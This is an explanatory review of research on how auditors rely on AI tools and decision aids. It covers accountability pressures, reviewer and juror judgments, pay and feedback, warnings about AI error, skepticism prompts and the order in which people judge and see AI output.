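In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs and actions to others. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) describe two kinds. Under outcome accountability, others judge a decision by how it turned out, as when investors sell shares in a company with poor results whether or not its managers are to blame. Under process accountability, others judge how the person reached the decision. If a senior accepted the AI system's loan grades in the Heartland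 case, a reviewer judging the process would ask how the senior checked the grades, while a reviewer judging the outcome would wait to see how many borrowers defaulted.

Earlier research found that outcome accountability had mostly negative side effects and that process accountability improved judgment in a wide range of tasks. But *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, by Hoffmann and colleagues, found no such benefit from process accountability.

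Audit managers review the work before the firm gives its opinion, while they can still question the senior auditor. Regulators inspect it afterwards. In the United States, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) choose some audits and examine parts of the file, so they depend far more on what the team wrote down. Managers and inspectors both look mainly at process. A lawsuit usually begins with a bad outcome, such as investors' losses, and the lawyers then look for faults in the process.

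An audit senior has much more reason to work out whether an AI system is right when they don't know what the reviewer thinks of it, because they have to prepare for objections from both sides. If the senior knows the reviewer trusts the system, the easy option is to agree with it, even when its grades look odd. If the senior knows the reviewer distrusts models, they can avoid an argument by using a traditional test, even when the model is better.

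Donnelly (2017), in *Three Studies Examining Accountability in Auditing*, found that when auditors answered to two parties in conflict, the difference in power between the parties affected the auditors' decisions.

### What the early decision-aid experiments found

Audit researchers encountered this problem long before machine learning, in experiments on decision aids such as formulas and checklists. *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings* (Ashton, 1990) tested the effects of financial incentives, performance feedback and a requirement to justify judgments. These pressures improved the performance of auditors who worked unaided, but the benefit largely disappeared when auditors had a decision aid.

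One explanation is that auditors may feel pressure to be more accurate than an accurate aid. An auditor who always follows the aid can only match its accuracy, so doing better requires overruling it somewhere. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, the auditors initially rejected 36, only six of which were wrong. If auditors put extra effort into finding more reasons to overrule a tool like that, both agreement and accuracy can fall.

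The aid can still help. *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk*, a later experiment on auditors' use of decision aids, cites Ashton's 1992 follow-up among the evidence that aids generally make decisions more accurate.

*The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* summarizes a 1997 study by Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei, in which auditors relied more on an aid that predicted management fraud when an audit failure would have more serious consequences. This finding concerns the auditors' agreement with the aid. Higher stakes do not make fraud easier to predict, so they give little reason to expect better accuracy.

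The experiment also drew attention to deliberate departures from the aid, which are not always mistakes. Suppose an aid puts the chance of fraud at 5% and therefore predicts "no fraud". Extra tests costing $20,000 would catch any fraud, while an undetected fraud would cost the firm $1 million. Skipping the tests has an expected cost of $50,000, so the auditor should run them despite the prediction. A researcher who measured only agreement with the aid would count this as under-reliance.

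*The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* (Jones, Brown and Wheeler, 2001) compared participants who never had to justify their decisions, those who always had to, and those who had to only when they disagreed with the aid.

| Rule | Agreement with the aid | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Justify every decision | No increase | Better without an aid, no better with one |
| Justify only disagreement | Increased in all conditions | Partial support for an advantage over justifying every decision |

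*Effects reported by Jones and colleagues.*

Jones and colleagues recommend the second rule for increasing an aid's influence, since a firm could easily build it into the software. The rule makes disagreeing with the aid more work than agreeing, which should raise accuracy when the aid is usually right, even if people get no better at recognising its errors.

In the 100-output example, suppose a rule of this kind leads auditors to drop half of their rejections, regardless of whether the output was right. They would then follow 75 of the 90 right outputs instead of 60, and seven of the ten wrong ones instead of four. Correct decisions would rise from 66 to 78, but at the earlier cost ratio of ten, the total cost of errors would also rise, from 70 to 85. The rule would do more harm than good at any cost ratio above five.

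### Choosing whatever is easiest to defend

Fear of a lawsuit can increase auditors' reliance on a tool. In *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk*, all three factors in the title increased auditors' reliance on a decision aid, although the combined effect of complexity and litigation risk depended on the level of time pressure auditors felt. The paper's argument about litigation draws on 1993 research by Jennings and colleagues. In that research, when a material misstatement came to light, jurists treated the firm's aid as a standard of performance and held auditors more liable if they had departed far from it. Auditors who expect this have a reason to follow the aid whether or not they believe it.

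Fear of criticism can also keep auditors from using new tools. *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?* (Kang, Piercey and Trotman, 2020) tested a proposed rule that would protect auditors from second-guessing if they could show that they had reached their judgment with care, which supporters hoped would encourage new methods. The rule made audit managers and seniors less likely to choose innovative procedures, particularly when audit risk was high, even though they thought those procedures were more effective than traditional ones. A supplementary experiment suggested that the effect persisted even when the firm's national office assured auditors that the procedures were reasonable.

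In the literature review *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors’ data analytics journey*, Li explains that the rule may have made auditors focus on defensibility, and familiar procedures are easier to defend. Kang and colleagues' experiment is good evidence of defensive avoidance because the auditors' choices contradicted their own view of what worked.

The two experiments had opposite results, but the auditors may have followed the same logic in both, choosing whichever option was easier to defend. Auditors have to justify ignoring an aid their firm has supplied, or choosing a new procedure over an old one. If so, auditors who now avoid AI tools for defensive reasons might start following them for the same reasons once the tools become standard, without having learned anything about when the tools are right.

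### How reviewers and jurors judge analytics

Emett, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing with data and analytics*, found that auditors' fear of reviewers has some basis. Their participants were audit partners and managers who had reviewed either other firms' audits or quality within their own firm. Each assessed an audit that used either data analytics or traditional procedures. Both versions supported the same statistical conclusions and gave the same level of assurance.

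In the first experiment, reviewers with an average of 17 years of audit experience rated the analytics as lower in quality. They seemed to use an "effort heuristic", judging the quality of work by the effort it took, and the analytics appeared to take the engagement team less effort. In *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (2020), a Journal of Accountancy interview with the researchers, Elaine Mauldin notes that reviewers ignored the cost and effort that firms put into developing the tools.

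The second experiment tested this explanation more directly, with reviewers who averaged 24 years of experience. Before the review, each read one of two speeches. One praised effort, and the other argued that a good audit depends on how well the team does the work, not how hard it works. Neither mentioned analytics. Reviewers who read the first speech again rated analytics lower, but those who read the second rated both approaches about equally. According to the interview, the second speech changed whether reviewers treated effort as a sign of quality, but not how much effort they thought the analytics took.

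Equal ratings were correct in these experiments because both approaches gave the same assurance. The experiments did not include an analytic that saved time by skipping something important, and a speech against judging work by effort might make reviewers too lenient toward one. The participants were also not PCAOB inspectors, who may view analytics differently.

Jurors, by contrast, seem to favor analytics. In *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion and Use of Audit Data Analytics*, they took analytics as a sign of a better audit and were less likely to find the auditors negligent. According to a summary of the study, *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023), this depended on the auditors' opinion of the client's internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. Jurors saw traditional sampling as more negligent than analytics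 when the auditors had approved the controls. If the auditors had issued an adverse opinion, jurors blamed them less whichever method they had used.

The same test might therefore look weak to a quality reviewer and strong to a jury. An auditor who thinks only about defending the audit file would have to guess whether a reviewer or a jury will read it.

### Inspection risk and auditors' beliefs about ability

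In *Enhancing Auditors' Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk*, Cao, Duh and colleagues (2022) examined why the prospect of an inspection might lead some auditors to rely more on analytics and others to rely less. They varied whether Big 4 auditors faced a high or low risk of inspection. They also prompted some auditors to adopt a fixed mindset, the belief that ability can't be changed, and others to adopt a growth mindset, the belief that ability can develop.

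Under the fixed mindset, auditors relied less on data analytics when inspection risk was high than when it was low, but under the growth mindset they relied more. If the two effects are similar in size, an experiment that ignored mindset would have found that inspection risk made no difference.

Li's review offers a reason for the reversal. People with a fixed mindset tend to attribute failure to a lack of ability, so an inspector's criticism of an unfamiliar method would reflect badly on them personally. People with a growth mindset tend to attribute failure to a lack of effort and see a new method as a chance to learn.

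The result gives firms a way to reduce avoidance of analytics, but it does not show better calibration. Li describes the outcome as a decision to adopt analytics, which auditors make before deciding whether to believe a particular result. An auditor with a growth mindset might eagerly choose an analytic and then accept a faulty chart. Li expects these auditors to investigate more of the anomalies that analytics reveal, but notes that Cao and colleagues did not test the auditors' skepticism.

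Inspection can also affect which accounts auditors focus on. *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* reports an experiment with 182 experienced auditors on accounts where the risk of inspection and the risk of misstatement do not match. The researchers expected auditors to respond to inspection risk, the more immediate threat, at the expense of the accounts more likely to be misstated. The American Accounting Association's summary of the study warns that inspection pressure can distort audit plans, and suggests that regulators choose more of their inspections at random so that auditors have less reason to guess what will be examined. Inspection pressure could distort reliance on tools in the same way, if auditors check a tool's output most carefully in the accounts inspectors favour and hardly at all elsewhere.

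### Pay and immediate feedback

Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) reviewed research on monetary incentives, which seem simpler than making people explain their judgments. They found that the incentives often do not improve performance and that their effects on effort vary widely. A bonus also had no effect in an experiment in which people checked data extracted by an AI.

Rewards for skepticism also work less well when a tool raises many false alarms. Li describes an experiment by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues in which consistent rewards encouraged auditors to be skeptical, but only when the analytic's false-positive rate was lower. Investigating a false alarm uses time from the budget and can annoy the client, and a reward may not make up for that.

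More encouraging evidence comes from outside auditing. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments at the Wharton School, people solved seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

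In the first experiment, people who consulted the AI followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the AI were also more confident than those who worked alone (77.0% versus 65.3%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

The third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people recruited online. One group received $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The control group received neither bonuses nor feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the AI.

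| | Control group | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct answers, AI right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers, AI wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers, no AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

*The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the AI.*

People followed more right answers and rejected more wrong ones, which is better calibration by the standard used for interventions X and Y. The published rates imply that d′, the measure of how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones, rose from 0.31 to 1.22. None of the audit experiments on explanations, accuracy figures or participation shows a comparable improvement, because none tested both right and wrong outputs.

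Even with pay and feedback, people who consulted the AI still followed more than half of its wrong answers. Among those who used it on at least two puzzles, accuracy was about 44 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right, compared with about 50 points in the control group.

Much of the improvement may have come from people working harder on the puzzles and noticing when the AI's answer differed from their own. Pay and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points on the puzzle without the AI (last row of the table) and by 15 points on the puzzles where the AI was wrong. Compared with working alone, a faulty AI lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 points in the group with pay and feedback. Those two drops may not really differ, since each person solved only one puzzle without the AI, but they don't suggest that pay and feedback protected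 people from the AI's influence beyond making them better at the puzzles.

This matters for auditing because effort helps only when the auditor can work out the answer. Offering a senior auditor a bonus to try harder can help them trace a flagged payment to its invoice, but even a very large bonus may not help them value a drilling patent.

Shaw and Nave also tested pay and feedback only together. The money may have made people try harder, and the feedback may have taught them that the AI was often wrong, which would make the feedback a form of accuracy information. Separating the two effects would require four groups, with pay alone, feedback alone, both and neither.

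The second experiment tested the effect of time pressure. A 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not make people consult the AI more often (49.9% of puzzles with the limit, 53.9% without). In the decision-aid experiment, by contrast, auditors relied more on the aid when they had less time.

### Whether audits can supply the feedback

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people. A manager of auditors could easily offer the same payments but would struggle to give the same feedback.

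Feedback is most practical for routine tests. An auditor who investigates a flagged payment may find out within days whether it was improper. But auditors mostly learn about the outputs they investigate. In the ledger example, a team that followed up all 1,089 flags would discover that 999 were false alarms, but would learn nothing about the ten misstatements the tool had missed. Such feedback could lead auditors to distrust the flags without changing their trust in the unflagged entries.

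The accuracy of a complex estimate becomes known late, if ever, and by then the senior may have left the firm. It is also a poor basis for pay, because paying auditors according to how Heartland's loans performed would reward luck in the property market along with good judgment.

Real tools also make errors less often. Shaw and Nave's AI was wrong about half the time, so a person who followed it blindly would have encountered about three errors in a few minutes. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the same person would need about 30 outputs to encounter three errors, and would have to learn the true answer each time.

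Auditors get comments from managers and inspectors sooner than they learn whether the final number was right. However, a manager who approves a workpaper is giving an opinion about the work, and an inspector usually judges whether the file contains enough evidence, not whether the number was right. If a manager trusts the tool too much, the senior will learn to do the same from the manager's quick comments.

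Firms could get closer to the conditions of the Wharton experiment in training by giving auditors old cases with known answers, or a copy of a ledger with planted errors, and telling them after each decision whether they were right to follow the tool. The cases should include both sound and faulty outputs. It is unclear whether what auditors learn would carry over to real clients, because Shaw and Nave measured performance only while the pay and feedback were in place.

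### What reviewers should ask

Many review systems probably make it harder to disagree with a tool than to agree with it, without anyone intending this. If a senior overrides the tool, the manager wants to know why, but a senior who accepts the output can just attach it to the workpaper. This resembles the rule that increased agreement in Jones and colleagues' experiment. A manager who distrusts analytics can create the opposite bias by questioning only the seniors who follow them.

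The remedy is to require auditors to give reasons for agreeing with the tool as well as for overriding it. For the $49,500 payment posted on a Sunday night, a senior could be asked in either case what evidence from outside the tool supports the decision. A senior who accepted the flag might cite a missing approval, and one who dismissed it might cite the second manager's email. Neither "the tool scored it 80" nor "the tool often gets these wrong" would be enough.

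Requiring auditors to explain every decision, whether they agree or disagree with the tool, removes the incentive to choose one or the other just to avoid writing an explanation. Jones and colleagues found that justifying every decision did not improve performance when people had an aid, which is a reason not to expect too much from this rule. To improve calibration as well, the explanations would have to include evidence that differs depending on whether the output is right or wrong.

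The form of a justification may matter as much as the requirement to write one. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, compared supporting, balanced and component memos in a case based on a real client that had experienced fraud, and found that the kind of memo affected auditors' judgments. A memo that only has to support a conclusion encourages the auditor to collect arguments for a decision already made, and a tool's output provides them ready-made. A reviewer could instead ask the auditor to give the best evidence against the decision and explain how they dealt with it.

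No team could write such reasons for every output of a tool that scores 100,000 entries. Reviewers could ask for them on every output that could have a material effect, and on a random selection of the rest, including entries the tool did not flag. If the senior doesn't know in advance which decisions the manager will pick, the senior can no longer avoid having to give reasons by agreeing with the tool.

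## Skepticism prompts, warnings and short writing exercises

A manager's questions usually come after a senior has decided what to do with a tool's output. Firms can also try to influence the decision beforehand, with a sentence on the screen or a writing task that takes a few minutes. These interventions are easy enough to add to every audit, so it matters whether they help auditors tell good outputs from bad ones or only make them warier.

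| What the intervention aims to change | What the auditor does | Output or advice in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to weaknesses | Lists the weaknesses of a particular test | Weak only |
| General doubt | Reads that AI makes mistakes | Right and wrong, but no auditors took part |
| Motivation | Ranks reasons for finding the work rewarding | No tool, or a sound one |
| Defensiveness | Writes about a professional strength | Sound only |

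### Listing a test's weaknesses before seeing the result

The clearest result with auditors predates machine-learning tools. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, used a case in which audit seniors predicted a bank's interest income for the year by multiplying the average loan balance by an average interest rate, then compared the prediction with the bank's own figure. Many audit data analytics make the same kind of comparison with more data. The seniors' test was weak because it used only the balances at the start and end of the year and lumped all types of loan together, so it could easily miss a large misstatement.

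The first experiment showed that auditors judged this test by its result. For some of the 65 seniors, the prediction came within $146,200 of the bank's figure, well below the materiality threshold of $525,000. For the others, it was off by $792,300. The method was equally weak in both cases, but seniors with the reassuring result rated the strength of the evidence 3.9 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for the rest.

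Everyone then repeated the calculation with quarterly balances for each type of loan, and the result pointed to a material misstatement. When the seniors rated the first test again, the two groups gave it 2.7 and 2.8. Both groups evidently knew what was wrong with the first test, but the group with the reassuring result had not applied that knowledge until they saw a better test.

Glover and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people examine evidence less critically when it supports the conclusion they prefer. Of 68 similar auditors, 56 said they would rather find no significant difference, mainly because that means less work.

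The second experiment used only the reassuring result, with 84 different seniors and 90 graduate students in an auditing course. Before calculating anything, half of each group had to list at least one weakness in how the team had performed the same test the year before.

| | No prompt | Weakness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Audit seniors | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Graduate students | 2.9 | 2.8 |

*Mean rated strength of the evidence, out of 7.*

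The prompt lowered the seniors' ratings (p < 0.001) but made no detectable difference to the students' (p = 0.64). The interaction has a one-tailed p of 0.01, or about 0.02 two-tailed. If the ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 from the first experiment are a fair benchmark, the prompt removed a little more than half of the seniors' overestimate.

Glover and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge. A prompt can only remind people of what they already know, and the students had little training in what makes such a test precise. The students' initial ratings were low but still had room to fall, since their average dropped from 2.9 to 1.8 after they saw the quarterly calculation. Apparently they could recognise the test's weakness when they had a better one to compare it with, but could not identify that weakness on their own.

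This is a problem for machine-learning tools because a senior who understands why annual averages are imprecise may know no more than a student about how a model's training data could distort a loan grade. If asked to list the model's weaknesses, the senior might write something vague and carry on. A firm could supply a list of likely weaknesses instead, but the experiment did not test that.

In theory, a prompt should work better before the calculation, because the auditor does not yet have a favourable result to protect. However, every prompted participant answered before calculating, so the experiment does not show whether a later prompt would fail. In the first experiment, auditors later corrected their view, but only after a second, more laborious calculation.

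The experiment also does not show whether the prompt improved calibration, because every participant evaluated a weak test. Seniors who have just listed a test's weaknesses might also give a lower rating to a strong test, such as the quarterly calculation.

### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

A warning requires less knowledge than a weakness prompt because the reader does not have to name a flaw. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants, who were not clinicians, decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease by judging whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always those with one particular 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI, to test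 whether they had picked up its mistake.

In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
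| 1: "20% wrong" (64 people) | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" (52 people) | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no accuracy information (59 people) | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning (100 people) | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning (98 people) | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning (81 people) | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning (84 people) | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI (78 people) | 4% | 6% |

*Error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. Figures for experiment 2 average two subgroups.*

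Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that firms and regulators should emphasise the risk of error rather than accuracy. The group averages are in the order this would predict, but the direct comparison between the two framings gives almost no support (p = 0.997 in the second half of the samples with AI help). The only significant difference at any stage was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in that same half (p = 0.02).

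People's estimates of the AI's error rate also count against the framing explanation. The AI was wrong on about 17% of the samples. People who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%, while those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%. If the positive wording had made the AI seem more reliable, the first group should have guessed lower than the second. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song. In those, people given either framing accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations than people given no accuracy information, and the two framings did not differ in their effect.

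The general warning had the same wording in the second and third experiments. It worked in the second (p = 0.005 for the overall difference) but had little effect in the third while the AI was on. Warned participants in the third experiment made errors on 32% of the critical samples, compared with 4% for people who never had the AI. The task was easy, but the AI led both warned and unwarned participants into mistakes they would rarely have made alone.

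Vicente and Matute see a benefit from the warning in the third experiment, after the AI was turned off. At that point, the warned group no longer made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI (p = 0.485), whereas the unwarned group did (p = 0.001). But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the warning reduced the AI's after-effect.

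These experiments have an advantage over most audit studies because the AI gave both right and wrong advice. In the first experiment, accuracy information appears to have improved calibration, since participants followed fewer wrong recommendations and their performance on the samples the AI got right did not seem to change.

However, people could ignore correct advice with almost no harm, because they could usually see the answer for themselves. In the third experiment, the AI's advice helped mainly on samples with the opposite 60:40 mix, where people made errors 13% of the time without it. With it, warned participants made errors 5% of the time and unwarned participants 3%. That gap is small, but doubting correct advice could do much more harm when an auditor is valuing a drilling patent and has no easy way to work out the answer alone.

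### From doubting an output to changing a decision

A warning can fail at several points. Suppose an auditor reads that a tool makes mistakes and then sees the flag on the $49,500 payment. For the warning to work, the auditor has to doubt the flag, look for other evidence, find the second manager's approval, and then dismiss the flag. An auditor who doubts the flag but does not look for evidence, or who looks in the wrong folder, may treat the flag as if there had been no warning.

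*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use AI to complete a task. It distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, with or without success) and reliance (letting the answer affect the decision). All 18 studies it classifies examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when a warning leaves reliance unchanged, researchers often can't tell which step failed.

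In the review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions that organisations could easily adopt. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention lowered people's general trust in AI as a source but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation.

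A third experiment in the review, by Bo, Wan and Anderson, measured both over-reliance and appropriate reliance. In it, 400 people worked on logic problems and numerical estimates with advice from a language model. A standing disclaimer and two changes to how the advice appeared each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. This would happen if people followed less of both the wrong advice and the right advice.

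Blanchard and colleagues find it more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong found that descriptions of an AI's typical errors helped people detect mistakes and rely on the AI more appropriately across three kinds of task. The evidence is still limited, and none of the reviewed studies compared riskier and safer content in the same experiment. Unlike a general warning, a description of typical errors gives readers a reason to check some outputs more closely than others, much as a confidence score does.

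Self-reports are a poor guide to whether warnings change behaviour. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people used an AI system. Participants reported checking consequential or questionable claims more often, but in the logs, most interactions continued without any explicit response to the warning, and direct scrutiny did not increase significantly across participants. Participants rated 70% of the warnings about possible false information as helpful, and 80% of those about relying on the AI for health or legal matters. An audit firm that surveyed its staff about a new warning could get similarly favourable answers even if the warning did not change their workpapers.

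### Reminding auditors why the work interests them

Even auditors who know how to check an output may not want to make the effort. Kadous and Zhou (2019) tried to strengthen auditors' intrinsic motivation, which comes from the work itself rather than from rewards such as a bonus, by asking them to rank a list of intrinsic reasons for doing their work. According to Holmstrom and Peters, auditors whose intrinsic motivation was more prominent in their minds attended to a wider range of information, processed it more deeply and considered more relevant evidence before reaching a conclusion.

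Auditors need these habits to tell a right output from a wrong one. A wider search may turn up an approval that clears a flagged payment or a pattern of sales that a tool missed, so the prompt could in principle raise sensitivity as well as caution. But Kadous and Zhou did not study reliance on AI, so their results do not show whether auditors would search more widely once a tool had given them an answer.

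Holmstrom and Peters have designed two experiments involving generative AI. Their registered-report proposal sets out the hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable subgroup later. It draws on self-determination theory, which holds that motivation depends on the needs for autonomy (control over one's actions), competence (a sense of skill) and relatedness (connection with other people). Generative AI could weaken all three if auditors mostly review its work, learn less from doing tasks themselves, and put their questions to a system instead of a colleague.

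In the first experiment, junior auditors will either complete a task on a bank's allowance for loan losses themselves or prompt generative AI to complete it. They will then rate their motivation and take a cognitive reflection test. In the second experiment, more senior auditors will do the loan task in one of these two ways and then make a judgment in a later audit task. Some will rank intrinsic motivators, while others will rank items unrelated to auditing, so that both groups spend similar time on a similar exercise.

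In a proposal that does not report results, Holmstrom and Peters predict that using AI will lower motivation and the quality of the later judgment, and that the motivation prompt will help most after AI use. Peters's earlier experiment gives a reason for caution about the first prediction, since it found no sign that lower vigilance toward an automated tool's work carried over into the next task. Lower motivation could still carry over, especially when the auditor has handed over a whole task.

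Even if the predictions hold, the results won't show whether the prompt helps auditors decide when to follow the AI. Holmstrom and Peters chose a loan task that the AI can complete adequately on its own, so participants will have no faulty output to catch. The second experiment measures judgment on later work, and could show only that a motivation prompt protects auditors' thinking in the rest of the audit.

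### Writing about one's own skills

Some auditors may discount a tool because it makes their expertise seem less valuable. In research that Peecher and colleagues describe for Illinois accountants, experienced auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most placed analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skill and others about their weakest.

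The auditors then received an audit case that appeared unrelated. The client's managers had valued an asset using an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts expected future income into a value today. A valuation specialist told the auditors that the rate was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in both versions of the case, but the specialist had relied heavily on AI in one and less heavily in the other.

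Auditors who wrote about their weakest skill gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI. They also thought the specialist was less competent and the advice was worse. Auditors who wrote about their strongest skill did not discount the advice in this way.

The first experiment could not show that writing about a strength helped, because writing about a weakness might have made the other group unusually defensive. The second experiment therefore added a group that did a neutral task, describing what they had noticed on their way to work. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than this neutral group did, so the exercise seems to increase reliance above its ordinary level.

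The researchers collected responses on paper and in person, at several Dutch audit firms and at training events, which kept participants from being distracted. Sebastian Stirnkorb, one of the researchers, calls the effects strong and consistent across additional tests, according to Gies College of Business. Neither that account nor the article for Illinois accountants gives sample sizes or group averages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

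The specialist was right in every version, so greater reliance meant less under-reliance. Self-affirmation might increase reliance by relieving a threat to auditors' self-regard, so that they judge the advice on its merits. They should then still reject bad advice. Or it might simply put them in a more agreeable mood, which would make them more likely to accept bad advice too.

The comparison between the two kinds of specialist is weak evidence that the exercise does more than make auditors agreeable. General agreeableness should raise reliance on both kinds of advice, whereas the working paper by Peecher and colleagues describes the exercise as mitigating a reaction specifically to advice that relies more on AI. The comparison does not show how auditors who had done the exercise would respond to a specialist whose AI had used the wrong data.

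The researchers also suggest that firms call AI training "skill building" instead of "upskilling", because "upskilling" implies that auditors lack expertise. This extends the theory sensibly, but the experiments tested a writing exercise, not the name of a training course. Like growth-mindset messages, the exercise addresses what a new technology implies about the auditor, and it gives no information about whether a particular output is right.

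### Whether more skepticism means better calibration

With AI, the first difficulty is deciding what auditors should be skeptical about. Regulators tend to treat skepticism as something auditors need more of, but an instruction to "be more skeptical" could lead a senior to doubt either the AI or the client. In the discount-rate case, auditors who doubted the AI-reliant advice accepted more of management's aggressive estimate, so Peecher and colleagues describe them as less skeptical. The Heartland seniors faced the same choice, because doubting the AI system meant siding with the bank.

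Nolder and Kadous observe that regulators generally call skepticism an attitude, while practitioners often call it a mindset. An attitude is usually toward something, such as a client's forecast, whereas a mindset is a way of thinking that can carry over from one task to another, even if the subject is different.

This kind of carry-over does seem to happen. In *Can Multitasking Influence Professional Skepticism?*, auditors who first completed a task that required concrete thinking were more skeptical in a later, unrelated task with a narrow and complete set of evidence. The counterarguing mindset in Peters's experiment likewise reduced the loss of skepticism toward an automated tool's work. But an auditor in this mindset can also argue against a sound output. Calibration improves only if the auditor finds better objections to wrong outputs than to right ones.

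A warning can do more harm than good if it makes auditors doubt right and wrong outputs equally. In the example of 100 outputs, the auditors initially follow 60 right outputs and four wrong ones. If a general warning makes them reject a quarter of each, they follow 45 right outputs and three wrong ones, and correct decisions fall from 66 to 52. If rejecting a right output counts as one unit of harm and following a wrong one counts as ten, total harm rises from 70 to 75, even though over-reliance has fallen. Such a warning would reduce total harm only if following a wrong output were more than 15 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, because these auditors follow 15 right outputs for every wrong one.

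A more specific warning could work better while causing less doubt. Suppose the firm knows that the tool performs poorly on entries that staff post by hand, and that these entries account for three of the four wrong outputs the auditors follow but only six of the 60 right ones. If the auditors reject all nine outputs, correct decisions fall from 66 to 63, but the cost falls from 70 to 46. If they check the nine properly and keep the six right ones, they make 69 correct decisions and the cost falls to 40, not counting the time spent on the checks.

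The firm needs test results for each type of entry before it can write the specific warning. It also has to update the warning when the tool changes, or auditors could keep checking manual entries closely after the tool's errors have shifted to other types of entry.

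## Designing the aid and the order of work

Besides using prompts and warnings, a firm can change the audit software itself so that auditors see a tool's output later, start with an empty response field, or need fewer steps to disagree with it. Every screen already has some order and starting state, even if the firm never considered them.

### Judging before or after seeing the output

Auditors who see a risk score before forming their own judgment may start from the score and adjust too little, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. If they record a judgment first, the score can't influence that judgment, but it can still influence their final decision.

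Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments, the first with 150 people in Spain, to test whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgment. Each person judged three defendants from witness testimony. A supposed AI system assessed the first two correctly and the third wrongly. About half the participants saw its assessment before judging and half afterwards. The wrong assessment made judgments less accurate, particularly when people saw it first. According to *Judge first, then ask*, a short guide to working with AI, people who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but those who saw the AI's assessment first did better when it was right.

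The design accounts for some of this gap. People who judged first had not yet seen the AI's mistake, so their judgments show how much harm the mistake does, but not whether judging first protects people who see it later. Agudo and colleagues describe two experiments that come closer to testing protection. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, people who answered before seeing wrong advice performed better and followed less of it, though they still followed some. In the other, Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Accuracy was highest when people made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's.

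In the reanalysis by Schoeffer and colleagues, by contrast, answering first made people less accurate. Both results make sense if people tend to keep an answer once they have given it, which would make them more accurate when the tool is wrong but less accurate when it is right.

Berger and colleagues examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the case independently, so no one has to change their mind. If the two agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by recombining decisions from their ten datasets and found it 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It helped the weakest third of decision-makers most (8 points, against 1.9 for the strongest third).

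| When person and AI disagreed | One person with AI advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer rejected the AI when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

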